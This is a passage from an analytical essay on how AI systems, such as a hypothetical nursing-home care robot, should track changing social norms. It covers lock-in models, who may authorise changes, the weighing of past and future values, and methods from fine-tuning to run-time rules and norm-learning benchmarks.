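A frozen assistant is at least easier to detect, because people use it less as their values move away from M. The formula for use gives 83% after 300 steps and 46% after 600. The equation for V leaves out this decline and keeps the assistant's influence at full strength however rarely anyone uses it. It therefore overstates the effect on people who are free to stop using the assistant, unlike a resident who needs the robot's arm to stand up.

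### After a sudden shift

Norms sometimes change suddenly, as they did at the families' evening about the camera. To model this, Tomašev and colleagues moved the environment by 0.8 in one step and measured how long 1,000 simulated users took to regain 90% of their earlier average utility. Recovery took longer when the assistant had a stronger influence on users, and was much faster when the assistant learned quickly. It was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, which means the assistant pulled users strongly towards an outdated picture.

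Tomašev and colleagues also ran a harsher test, in which the environment jumped by 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. Users with α = 0.5, whom the researchers describe as trapped, were still far from the new environment at the end and still using their assistants heavily.

That claim is too strong for these equations. The paper's stability proof shows that every disturbance eventually dies away, as long as the assistant keeps learning. At the default settings, the remaining distance halves roughly every 14 steps without an assistant's influence, every 32 steps with α at 0.1 and every 89 steps with α at 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the jump, when the strongly influenced users had had time for little more than one halving and were still adjusting. A frozen assistant would trap its users. After a jump of 0.8, they would stop 0.53 short and stay there.

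### Does an environment have a best set of values?

All of this assumes that there is an E to fall behind. That is reasonable for some manners. If everyone at the home has started knocking before they enter a room, a person or robot that still walks straight in will have a harder time. The assumption is much less reasonable for contested questions. American Democrats and Republicans are 50 points apart on same-sex marriage, and no single point on that scale serves them all best. The model allows a separate E for each group, but somebody still has to specify each one.

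E can also change for the worse. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a strong anchor in the past might protect people from the harmful ones. An assistant that held its American users to their 2020 attitudes would have resisted the rise in measured bias over the next four years.

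The environment also depends on the people in it, since a social norm consists largely of what other people expect. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to include this, with outside pressure pushing E forward and the population's average values holding it back. If the average pulls on E at the same rate as users learn, 0.05, norms move at half the speed of the outside pressure without an assistant's influence and at a third with it. They call this double stagnation, because users lag behind a norm that is also moving more slowly.

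This feedback also complicates audits. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the values by which people will later judge it. After eight years with the robot, residents may approve of its manners partly because they are used to them. An auditor who asks only those residents will get too favorable an answer, so the panel should include people who have never lived with such a robot.

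### Do assistants pull people towards their past?

The least supported assumption in the first equation is that an assistant draws users back towards their own earlier values. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) provides the best direct evidence. It describes assistants with memory whose accumulated picture of a user overrides what the user asks for now, collects public reports of this in everyday use, and recreates the conflict with six models. But an assistant can override a request without changing the user's mind, as when a resident asks for tea, gets the usual coffee, and still prefers tea.

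Evidence that chatbots change minds is stronger, but in two experiments people moved away from what they had believed before. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations about four moral dilemmas moved people's judgments in a particular direction, and that the shift was still present 14 days later. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

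So it is more likely that assistants pull people towards whatever views the assistants express. This considerably weakens the case that a learning assistant slows change in its users, since a chatbot that argues for new norms could speed that change up. It matters much less for a frozen assistant, because the algebra is the same whether M is a picture of the resident in 2026 or a set of principles that the robot's maker wrote that year. Either way, the pull is towards a fixed target, and the environment moves away from it.

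No one knows how strong the pull is. Tomašev and colleagues chose the default values for their simulations and did not measure them in people. If α were 0.01 instead of 0.1, users of a frozen assistant would move at 83% of the environment's speed, which would worry few people. The simulations also keep the same people throughout, while the nursing home's population changes. Newcomers arrive with values the robot did not shape, so a care home should be harder to hold back than a family that keeps the same robot for a decade.

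### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is the extreme form of this effect, in which a system's fixed values hold back later change in the values of its users or society. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it at the level of society, as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives become marginal or disappear.

Their mechanism doesn't need a frozen model at all. Imagine a group of people who are each trying to estimate some quantity, and an AI that learns from all their estimates and reports a combined answer. Each person treats that answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimate, and so counts that estimate twice. The AI then learns from the revised estimates, and everybody grows more confident without learning anything new. With N − 1 people and one AI, Qiu and colleagues prove that the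 group settles on a false answer whenever

(N − 1) × (the AI's trust in people) × (people's trust in the AI) > 1

With 100 people, lock-in occurs if each side gives the other's view slightly more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. The proof concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies only loosely to questions such as whether a robot should use first names. Still, it suggests that frequent retraining on users' own opinions does not reliably prevent lock-in and could even cause it.

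In simulations with 100 language-model agents, opinions on four political and social topics bunched near one extreme, much as the theory predicts. Qiu and colleagues found more mixed results in about 838,000 real conversations, collected over a year from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. The moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages became less varied over the year among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, though, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant effect.

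This is some evidence that people's messages became more alike, but weak evidence about their values. What people type to a chatbot depends on what they use it for, so their messages can change because they start using it for spreadsheets, even if their moral beliefs stay the same. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments.

### Training on nine centuries of change

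An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), tried to teach models how values change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues retrained Meta's Llama 3 models on 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, producing a smaller and a larger version for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time, and a 19-dimension questionnaire measures each model's values.

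The project sets three tasks for an AI system that moves through the centuries in order. In Follow, the system has to match the values of each century as it arrives. In Predict, it scores higher for being close to the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the system learns from the stand-ins and they learn from its output, which tests whether the stand-ins still develop roughly as people did in history.

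Qiu and colleagues compared plain retraining on each century's ratings with methods that project the trend in the ratings forward. Plain retraining scored best in Follow, and also in Predict (31.7 against 31.3), where forecasting should have had the advantage. Forecasting scored slightly higher only in Coevolve (39.0 against 38.6). The researchers call these results exploratory. The results give little reason to forecast future norms when regular updating does about as well.

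The stand-ins are the weak point because each began as a modern model and probably retains modern ideas. Qiu and colleagues found that the stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Almost all the texts are in English. The scoring in Predict also counts closeness to later centuries as progress, which assumes that later values are better. Each step lasts a hundred years, about eight times the expected life of the care robot.

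Later work has dealt with some of this. The 1913 and 1930 models contain much less of the present because their makers trained them from scratch on old text. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), which works on a timescale closer to a robot's, trains a model on successive survey rounds to predict a group's next answers from its earlier ones. This could help a maker predict what residents will expect in a few years, but tests would first have to show that the method can predict a reversal.

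## Whether a deployed system should follow a changed norm

Even a maker who knew exactly what residents would expect in 2035 would have to decide whether the robot should do it. The argument for updating runs as follows:

1. A system's conduct is acceptable only if it fits the norms of the people it works among.
2. Those norms have changed.
3. Someone with standing, meaning a right to decide as well as the technical means, can change the system.
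4. Therefore that person should change it.

The decision seems easy in the case of the nursing home's camera. After the families' evening, everyone expects the camera to be off when a guest arrives, but the robot leaves it on. The manager has the authority to change the setting. Turning the camera off makes residents slightly less safe, since they also fall during visits, but the people who bear that risk have accepted it.

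Many researchers would agree that a deployed system should follow a changed norm. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that a system built around a fixed objective may fail when people's priorities change. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, finds the same idea in several studies of systems that adapt over time. But Tzeng and Dignum leave open whose values should come first and who should decide, and most of the objections start from those questions.

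### Appropriateness as a pattern of approval

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give the best support for tying a machine's conduct to the people around it. They reject the idea that people share some deep objective that a machine could discover and serve. In their view, societies hold together because norms, courts and legislatures settle conflicts between people who still disagree. A machine therefore needs to learn what counts as appropriate in each place where it works.

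They define a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown, and a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. Conduct is normative when, by convention, people's sanctions encourage it or discourage the alternative, among strangers as well as within one family. By this definition, the home's camera norm changed once visitors routinely frowned at a camera left on and expected other visitors to do the same.

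*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2026) holds that norms change only through collective action. A developer can't make it polite to call people by their first names by releasing an update, and one user's annoyance doesn't mean the norm has changed. The developer also can't work out the right manners from first principles, because much of what a community approves of is arbitrary.

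Some norms are explicit, meaning people can state them as rules, while others are implicit, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation. A legislature can change a law by voting, but implicit norms shift slowly as people watch what others do and frown at. A robot that receives only a revised rulebook will therefore miss some changes.

All of this describes what people treat as appropriate, which may not be good, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. People once considered slavery appropriate. Politeness can keep people from discovering how many of their neighbours dislike an authoritarian government, and it burdens women with thankless tasks at work.

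### When the prevailing norm is unjust

Slavery is a counterexample to the first premise, because a machine that refused to go along with it would have behaved better than one that conformed. In a milder, more recent example, a system that matched average American attitudes every year would have grown more biased after 2021.

The usual solution is to fix a minimum set of rights and let other conventions change. For the care robot, the fixed rules might forbid hurting or humiliating residents, deceiving them about what it records, and giving anyone worse care because of their race, sex or sexuality. The home could still change whether the robot uses first names, how loudly it speaks, when cameras run and how often relatives receive reports.

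Leibo and colleagues doubt that there is a common core of morality to build into machines. They follow the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that people live by the thick, detailed morality of their own culture and feel breaches of its local norms as strongly as breaches of universal ones. A morality acceptable to everyone would have to be thin. This is a good objection to running a robot on universal principles alone, but a weaker objection to using them as a minimum, because local conventions can supply the rest. Leibo and colleagues also allow that some norms, such as those that limit harm, may not be arbitrary, because a society might struggle to survive without them. They take no position on whether such norms are timeless.

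A fixed rule can also turn out wrong in circumstances nobody foresaw. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that static moral rules cannot prevent harm, and cites the pandemic, when border closures separated families and quarantine overrode ordinary ideas about consent. A robot with an absolute rule against keeping residents from their families would have let visitors in during 2020. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in an emergency but never the bans on torture and slavery. A robot's basic rules could likewise include some that can be suspended in an emergency and others that cannot. Someone other than the robot should decide what counts as an emergency.

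### Testing whether a change is an improvement

A floor doesn't help with judging changes above it or deciding when to revise the floor itself. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that most alignment methods have the same limitation, because they record what people prefer but not why. Such a record doesn't distinguish the rejection of slavery from a shift in taste.

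Edelman and colleagues draw on moral philosophy for several tests of whether a change in values or norms is an improvement. A new value may be better if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. When two values conflict, a broader third value may explain when each should win. For example, respect for the other person can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. A new norm may be better if it lets a group reliably reach better outcomes. They also distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by outside pressure or manipulation.

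There is a strong case for a deployed system to follow the change in the camera norm, because that change corrected a false belief about what other people wanted. The case for following the rise in American bias is much weaker, because its suspected causes are mostly pressures on people, which don't show that their earlier attitudes were mistaken.

However, the people who apply the tests are also influenced by their own time and place. Defenders of slavery offered many reasons for it, and whether a norm leads to "better outcomes" depends on whose outcomes are counted.

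Moral Graph Elicitation, described by Edelman and colleagues, is one way to spread the judging among many people. A language model interviews participants about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, rather than which side they are on. People who began with a line from the Bible often ended up talking about whether the girl could consult someone with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgments form a graph, which an algorithm uses to identify the values the group considers wisest.

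In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. Such broad agreement on a divisive subject shows that people accept the method, which is useful to anyone who needs a mandate, but it doesn't show that the chosen values are better. A community growing more prejudiced might sincerely rate its new views as wiser.

### Whose norms count

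The second premise, that "those norms" have changed, assumes a group whose members have all changed their norms together. The home has residents in their eighties, staff in their twenties and visitors of every age, and the maker of its robot may sell the same model in 40 countries.

Leibo and colleagues think a single standard would satisfy nobody. Developers who try not to offend anyone produce chatbots that sound like corporate helplines. Leibo and colleagues would prefer many different systems, each adaptable by its own community of users. Two nursing homes could then choose different manners for their chatbots, but this wouldn't settle a disagreement within either home.

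People can settle some of those disagreements by taking turns. The game-theory survey describes work by Klassen and colleagues (2024), who assess how satisfied each party is over a period of time instead of after each output. If half the lounge wants music after dinner and half wants quiet, the robot can alternate evenings. Taking turns works badly for the camera, because someone it filmed on Tuesday gains nothing when it is off on Wednesday. Letting each visitor choose whether to be filmed would be fairer.

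When the home has to pick one rule, some people won't get the one they want. Leibo and colleagues argue that a shared system has to keep those people engaged as well as satisfy enough of the others. A manager should therefore ask how badly the minority would take a change, and a bare majority in favor may not be enough to justify it.

An apparent change may also be temporary. Tzeng and Dignum point out that people often compromise on their values for a while and then return to them, like an employee who prizes openness but withholds information from a client during a negotiation. If residents tolerate more noise in the week of a football final, the robot shouldn't conclude that they have stopped minding noise. McKinlay and colleagues say that a society's values change over years, decades or even centuries. A yearly review would be enough for most of the robot's conduct, with a faster process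 for the occasional rule that changes within a month.

### Who may change a robot in someone's home

A maker might reply that it owes nobody an update, because the robot met the norms of 2026. Großmann partly supports this reply, arguing that alignment should be judged against a target set in advance, as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. But the robot is still acting in 2034, when its maker has read the complaints about the camera and can no longer plead ignorance.

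A maker can have a reason to change a robot without having the right to. People wouldn't accept a furniture company rearranging their living room because tastes had changed. A maker that changes a robot's manners overnight does something similar, and the robot, unlike the furniture, talks to the people who live with it.

The maker can't get the mandate from its training data. Leibo and colleagues compare the people who rate a model's answers to jurors, because the maker can instruct them to apply its rubric and set their own preferences aside. A model trained on thousands of human ratings may therefore reflect the maker's policy rather than the raters' preferences.

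Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem, because somebody must now define a fair process. That difficulty is serious for a chatbot with a billion users, but much less so for a nursing home, which can hold a meeting, give people notice, try the new setting for a month and switch back if they dislike it.

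Doing nothing needs a justification too, given the risk of value lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

### Weighing past, present and future values

*Moral Change or Noise?* examines whether an AI should follow people's earlier moral preferences, their later ones, an average of the two, or neither when those preferences have changed. Its answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values.

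The philosopher Richard Pettigrew worked out a version of the average for individuals in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). His problem is how to make a decision when your values will change over the years it affects, perhaps because of the decision itself, as when someone joins the police and comes to care more about conformity. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group. Each self assigns a value to every option, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average:

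score = (past weight × past value) + (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose a woman bought her robot in 2026 partly because it addressed her formally. The invented figures below show how much she valued each form of address then, how much she values it in 2034, and how much she expects to value it in 2038.

| Form of address | 2026 | 2034 | 2038 |
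|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| First name | 3 | 6 | 7 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, first names score 5.6 and formal address scores 5.0. Changing the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives formal address 6.0 and first names 5.0. The choice therefore depends on how much her 2026 self should count, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting the weights.

The method works better for an individual than for an institution. The woman will be the same person in 2034 as she was in 2026, so she may feel some loyalty to what she used to care about. But most of the nursing home's 2026 residents will have died by 2034, and it is hard to see why their preferences about manners should bind people who never met them.

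People's future values deserve some weight when the home signs a contract that will still be running in 2038. But forecasts of attitudes have been poor, and the robot may influence what residents come to value. If makers could rely on such forecasts, they could defend almost any design by predicting that people will get used to it.

### Which norms could change

The positions differ most over how much they would protect from change.

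| Position | What may change | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Follow local norms | Anything, once the pattern of approval has shifted | Nothing |
| Fixed floor | Manners and conventions | Basic rights, such as safety and equal treatment |
| Tests of improvement | Any norm, if the new one corrects a mistake or works better | Norms that only pressure or fashion has weakened |
| Fair process | Whatever the people affected agree to | Whatever they have not agreed to change |
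| Pettigrew's weighting | Any norm, if present and future values outweigh past ones | Norms with enough support from past values |
| Keep what the owner bought | Only what the owner agrees to | Everything else |

For the care robot, combining these approaches looks better than using any one alone. Its manners can follow local norms, with a fair process for deciding when those norms have changed and a floor that limits both. The tests of improvement are most useful for revising the floor, which should rarely happen.

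### A care robot's assumptions about couples

Suppose the robot assumes an elderly man's male visitor is his brother and asks every widow about her late husband. It could easily have learned these habits from old text.

Part of this is a factual error, which the robot can avoid by asking who the visitor is. The couple can choose between "husband" and "partner", since that is a matter of convention. But whether the husband gets the same evening summary and the same privacy behind a closed door as a wife would is a question of equal treatment, so it belongs in the floor.

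A floor of equal treatment matters most if local opinion turns against gay couples. If residents and staff began to show disapproval of the word "husband" for a man's spouse, avoiding it would become the norm under Leibo and colleagues' definition, and a robot that tracked norms would start to say "friend". A vote of the residents might produce the same result. The floor prevents this as long as it covers words as well as services. A home in the European Union could take the rule from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation.

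The floor won't settle every question about couples. A married resident with dementia may start holding hands with another resident, while the robot sends his wife a summary each evening of who came to see him. He has a claim to privacy, his wife has a claim not to be deceived, and the staff may disagree about what is kind. Because the robot has no settled norm to follow, it should leave the matter out of the summary and let a person decide whether to speak to her.

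### An owner who wants the manners she bought

The woman who bought a formal robot has a stronger claim than the nursing home to keeping the old behavior. Leibo and colleagues treat conduct among family and friends separately from conduct among strangers because it depends on the people's shared history, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. If her robot has greeted her with "good morning, Mrs Hansen" for eight years, the national fashion for first names is no reason to stop, so the maker should offer her the change and let her refuse it.

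Mrs Hansen should also be able to change her own mind. If she asks for first names in 2034, the robot should use them, even though she chose different manners in 2026. Pettigrew's formula could in principle override her present wish, but asking her is simpler and more respectful than calculating when the choice is this easy to reverse.

Her claim weakens when other people are present. Suppose she has taught the robot an insulting word for the nationality of the carer who comes every morning. The carer never agreed to this, and the minimum standard should prohibit it even if the contract of sale allowed it.

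It is less clear what a companion robot should do when its user says an offensive word and nobody else is there. Leibo and colleagues worry about companion AIs that mirror a user's prejudices, which companies have a commercial reason to build because they want to please their customers. They describe a man who swapped racist jokes with a friend for about six months, came to mean them, and was later accused of a violent attack. A chatbot could have swapped those jokes with him instead. They suggest that a companion should represent the wider society's norms as well as its user's, and mildly object when the user breaks them, for instance by saying that a word may hurt people.

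That seems right for serious prejudice. For anything less, it would quickly become unbearable, and its maker's opinion isn't enough to justify a robot correcting an 80-year-old's vocabulary in her own kitchen. The robot may reasonably decline to repeat the word and explain why once, but it shouldn't keep lecturing her.

### A government that orders a change

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. For "ideological neutrality", the order requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate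 responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and it names DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as one such dogma.

The policy also affects models already in use, because it directs agencies to review and modify existing contracts (GovExec, 2025). In October 2026, a Pentagon memo told military buyers that compliance was mandatory and supplied template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

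As a customer, the government can ask that its software keep politics out of its answers, just as an employer can ask receptionists to keep their politics to themselves, but this right covers only what the government buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, was taking comments on a "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy". *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), an opinion piece in Techdirt, attacked the plan. Consumer-protection rules could affect the models that everybody uses, and a government would need a far stronger mandate for that than for its own purchases.

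An executive order is weak evidence that a social norm has changed. Leibo and colleagues note that informal norms sometimes follow a law, as people who thought it misguided come to endorse it. In other cases, those people never endorse it. Americans are so divided by party that a model which treated each administration's orders as the current norm might reverse its behavior every four years.

People also need to be able to tell what an order requires. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, describes a General Services Administration purchasing clause that became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. The agency, which handles much of the government's buying, removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment, a modest success for fair process. But the clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry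 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant and that people could interpret it very differently.

An order about norms can't change facts, however it is interpreted. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes the chatbot that the government launched on America.gov on September 29, 2026. At first it contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, though it still corrected other claims. The change led to speculation, still unproven, that the administration had interfered. Who won in 2020 is a question of fact, so the order's own truth-seeking principle calls for a truthful answer. A floor that includes honesty would let a government ask for a neutral tone but not for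 silence on an established fact.

Restrictions can also spread beyond the country that imposed them. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study by the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In the study, Anthropic's chatbot Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. If a model learns its norms from the governments that punish most severely, people elsewhere may live with restrictions that their own society never adopted.

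The American rules could apply to a care robot if the federal government bought one for a veterans' nursing home. The buyers could then test the robot's language model for unsolicited ideological content. Nobody has said whether calling a veteran's spouse "his husband" without being told to would count as such content.

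## Ways to change the norms a system follows

Suppose that by 2034 people at the nursing home expect residents to be addressed by surname until they invite something else, and the manager wants the robot to stop greeting everyone by first name. The robot's maker can retrain or edit its language model, or rewrite the document that guides such training. The manager can give the robot a written rule to read while it works, or let it learn from how residents react. These methods take from minutes to many months, and the home can use the quick ones without the maker's help.

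### Retraining, fine-tuning and editing the weights

The same billions of weights produce a model's grammar, its knowledge of medicines and its tendency to use first names, so changing one of these can disturb the others. The most thorough way to change the norms a model follows is to train a new model on newer text and new human ratings. This takes a developer months, costs a great deal of money and will also change many of the model's other behaviors.

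Fine-tuning is cheaper. The developer collects examples of the new conduct, such as greetings with surnames, and trains the existing model on them for a short time. A common shortcut called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights, W, as they are and trains a small addition to them:

new weights = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B might be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This addition, called an adapter, is a separate file, so an operator can remove it if residents dislike the result, or keep different adapters for different homes.

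Model editing aims to change a single association in a model. One method, ROME, finds the layer that seems to recall a fact and makes one small, calculated change to its weights. Ripa and Davies (2026) tested in *CounterMoral* whether ROME and other editing methods could change moral judgments as well as facts. They tried to make GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, complete 1,200 statements in an unexpected way, for example by saying that cheating on an exam shows "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Then they reworded the action ("bending the rules during an exam") or the verb and checked whether the new judgment still appeared.

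| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 16% | 18% |
| LoRA | 100% | 86% | 93% |
| ROME | 100% | 27% | 79% |
| SERAC (a second model answers relevant questions) | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| IKE (examples added to the prompt) | 100% | 81% | 57% |

ROME's edits nearly always worked in the original wording, but they held for only 27% of the reworded actions. A robot edited this way might greet a resident as Mr Berg but still call him Lars in the evening summary. LoRA did best on both kinds of rewording. SERAC and IKE don't change the model's weights, so their results are better evidence about adding instructions than about changing a trained model.

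These results may not apply to a care robot, because GPT2-XL is tiny by today's standards and Ripa and Davies scored one-word judgments rather than conduct. They found almost no side effects, but they consider their test for them limited. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have studied editing and continual training mostly as ways to update facts, and much less as ways to change norms. They give the example of a model trained mainly on pre-pandemic text, which might still treat remote work as unprofessional.

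The main reason to be careful about changing a model's weights is the risk of side effects. *Beyond Learning* (2026) warns that an update can worsen performance on tasks the previous version handled reliably, and that the usual fix requires more training and data. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example. The researchers built a simulated household to test models that control a robot, and fine-tuned an open model on social situations. The share of test episodes the model passed rose from 26.8% to 52.9%, mostly because it got better at carrying out its decisions. In the safety episodes, its pass rate rose from 30% to 47%, but the share in which it attempted a sensible response fell from 60% to 55%. There were only 100 safety episodes, so the drop may be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at pass rates would have missed it.

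A robot that runs its own model can use new weights without an internet connection once they are installed. The training has to happen elsewhere, and someone has to deliver the weights to the robot.

### The developer's written specification

Several developers publish a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. To change a norm, the developer rewrites the relevant passage, produces training examples that fit the new wording, trains a model on them and tests the result. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model also uses the principles to compare answers, and these comparisons are used for further training. People therefore don't have to rate every example again when a principle changes.

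OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a rule headed "Don't respond with NSFW content", which covered erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The February 2025 version changed the heading to "Don't respond with erotica or gore" and removed profanity from the rule's list. Anthropic's May 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some of them based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text that explains the reasons for what Anthropic asks of the model.

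Giving a model reasons may help it handle cases that no list of rules covers, such as a resident who wants her first name used in private but her surname in front of visitors. But reasons also make it harder to predict the effect of changing a single sentence, while a short rule about surnames is easier to check.

A dated revision shows what a developer wanted, which isn't always what society had come to expect. Ratings of cursing barely moved in Eriksson and colleagues' 20-year comparison, while OpenAI changed its rule within nine months. So the revision probably reflects a product decision more than a shift in manners. Stańczak and colleagues list legal experts, human-rights documents and public consultation as sources of such rules, but also the designers' own instincts.

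Rewriting the specification takes little work, but it doesn't by itself change a frozen model. The new wording takes effect in a home only after the developer trains a model on it and that model reaches the home's robot. The change then applies to every customer, including homes where everybody still likes first names. A specification is therefore a good place for a minimum set of basic rights, which should be the same everywhere, but not for one home's forms of address.

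### Run-time rules

A run-time rule is text that the model receives while in use. The manager writes "Use surnames unless the resident has asked for a first name", and the robot's software adds the sentence to the model's instructions before each reply. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing, and the manager can undo it by deleting the sentence. The model's weights don't change, so the robot's knowledge of medicines is unaffected, but a badly worded rule can still affect behavior its author didn't have in mind.

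The same approach works for safety classifiers, the filters that check a model's output before it reaches the user. Older classifiers learn fixed categories from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. Some newer classifiers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with open weights in October 2025, receive the policy as text with each message and decide whether the message breaks it. A home could give such a classifier its rule about surnames and have the robot rephrase any greeting that fails. However, the extra check takes time, and a classifier trained on many good examples of one particular problem can still be more accurate.

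Kim and colleagues used LUDIUS to test whether robots follow rules that contradict familiar manners. In one part, the robot receives the written rules of a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The researchers reversed these rules in 11 episodes so that, for instance, the robot had to serve children before elders. They tested seven leading models on each episode, for a total of 77 pairs of model and episode. The models had passed in 57 of these pairs under the original rules, and in 56 of those 57 they also passed with the rules reversed.

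The models evidently read the rules rather than just falling back on the usual custom. But the result of 56 out of 57 leaves out the 20 pairs that had failed under the original rules, so it overstates how often robots obey household rules. Over all 100 episodes about the family's customs, the seven models' pass rates ranged from 37% to 87%. The test also covers only one family, with simulated residents, and somebody had always told the robot the rule.

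Rules are harder to apply when people want different things. In the LUDIUS episodes built around competing interests, the best model passed 77%. A home that adds a rule after every complaint may end up with a long list of rules, some of which conflict, so each rule needs an owner and a review date.

A robot that runs its own model can follow written rules without a network connection, and the manager can edit them on the spot. However, the model may be weaker. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones, passed 62% of the episodes about family customs, compared with 87% for Claude Fable 5.2. A robot that sends each request to a larger model in a data centre would follow rules more reliably, but only while its network connection worked.

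Some norms, which Leibo and colleagues call implicit, can't be written down as rules. The robot would have to learn these by watching people.

### Learning from people's reactions

Fine-tuning also depends on people's reactions, but only on those the developer chose to reward. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the reward disappears once the model is in use. From then on, the people around the model can shape its conduct only if it responds to their reactions. A model with frozen weights can still learn from those reactions by keeping notes in its memory.

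*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer to a simulated café, shop or similar setting can learn an unstated rule. The paper compares this with a care-home worker's first day, when the worker has to pick up where to walk and when it is all right to change the television channel. The newcomer has 200 steps to discover a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X. The newcomer then has to finish new tasks without breaking it.

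The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%. Most of its difficulty was therefore in working out the rule, so a home should state its norms when it can.

The models learned mainly from their own mistakes, less from seeing others penalised with a red X, and hardly anything from seeing others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol kept one false theory while other agents made 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted it, and dropped the theory only after being penalised itself. A care robot that learned this way would have to offend residents before it improved. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some rules, which raised its score on similar but unfamiliar ones from zero to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

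### Copying habits that are not norms

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used silence as a more realistic form of disapproval. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, discussed exam questions with two other models that followed one of 48 invented rules, such as including a check mark or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". The other models shared their reasoning if the newcomer's message followed the rule, and otherwise answered only "No response."

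A memory of the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rules. The researchers therefore added a helper model that studied past discussions and rewrote the newcomer's messages before they were sent. Messages followed the rule 68.5% of the time with Gemma 4 31B as the helper and 34.5% of the time with GPT-5 Nano. Compliance also varied greatly by rule: messages included a required check mark in 79% of cases, but met the requirement to use the word "true" exactly twice in only about 6%.

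Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group harmless habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these along with the rule, and in many set-ups it copied them more often than it followed the rule. In one case the real rule was to include a lightning bolt. When describing the rule, the helper also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were all habits. In the nursing home, a robot might hear one nurse call everybody "love" and conclude that staff there are expected to.

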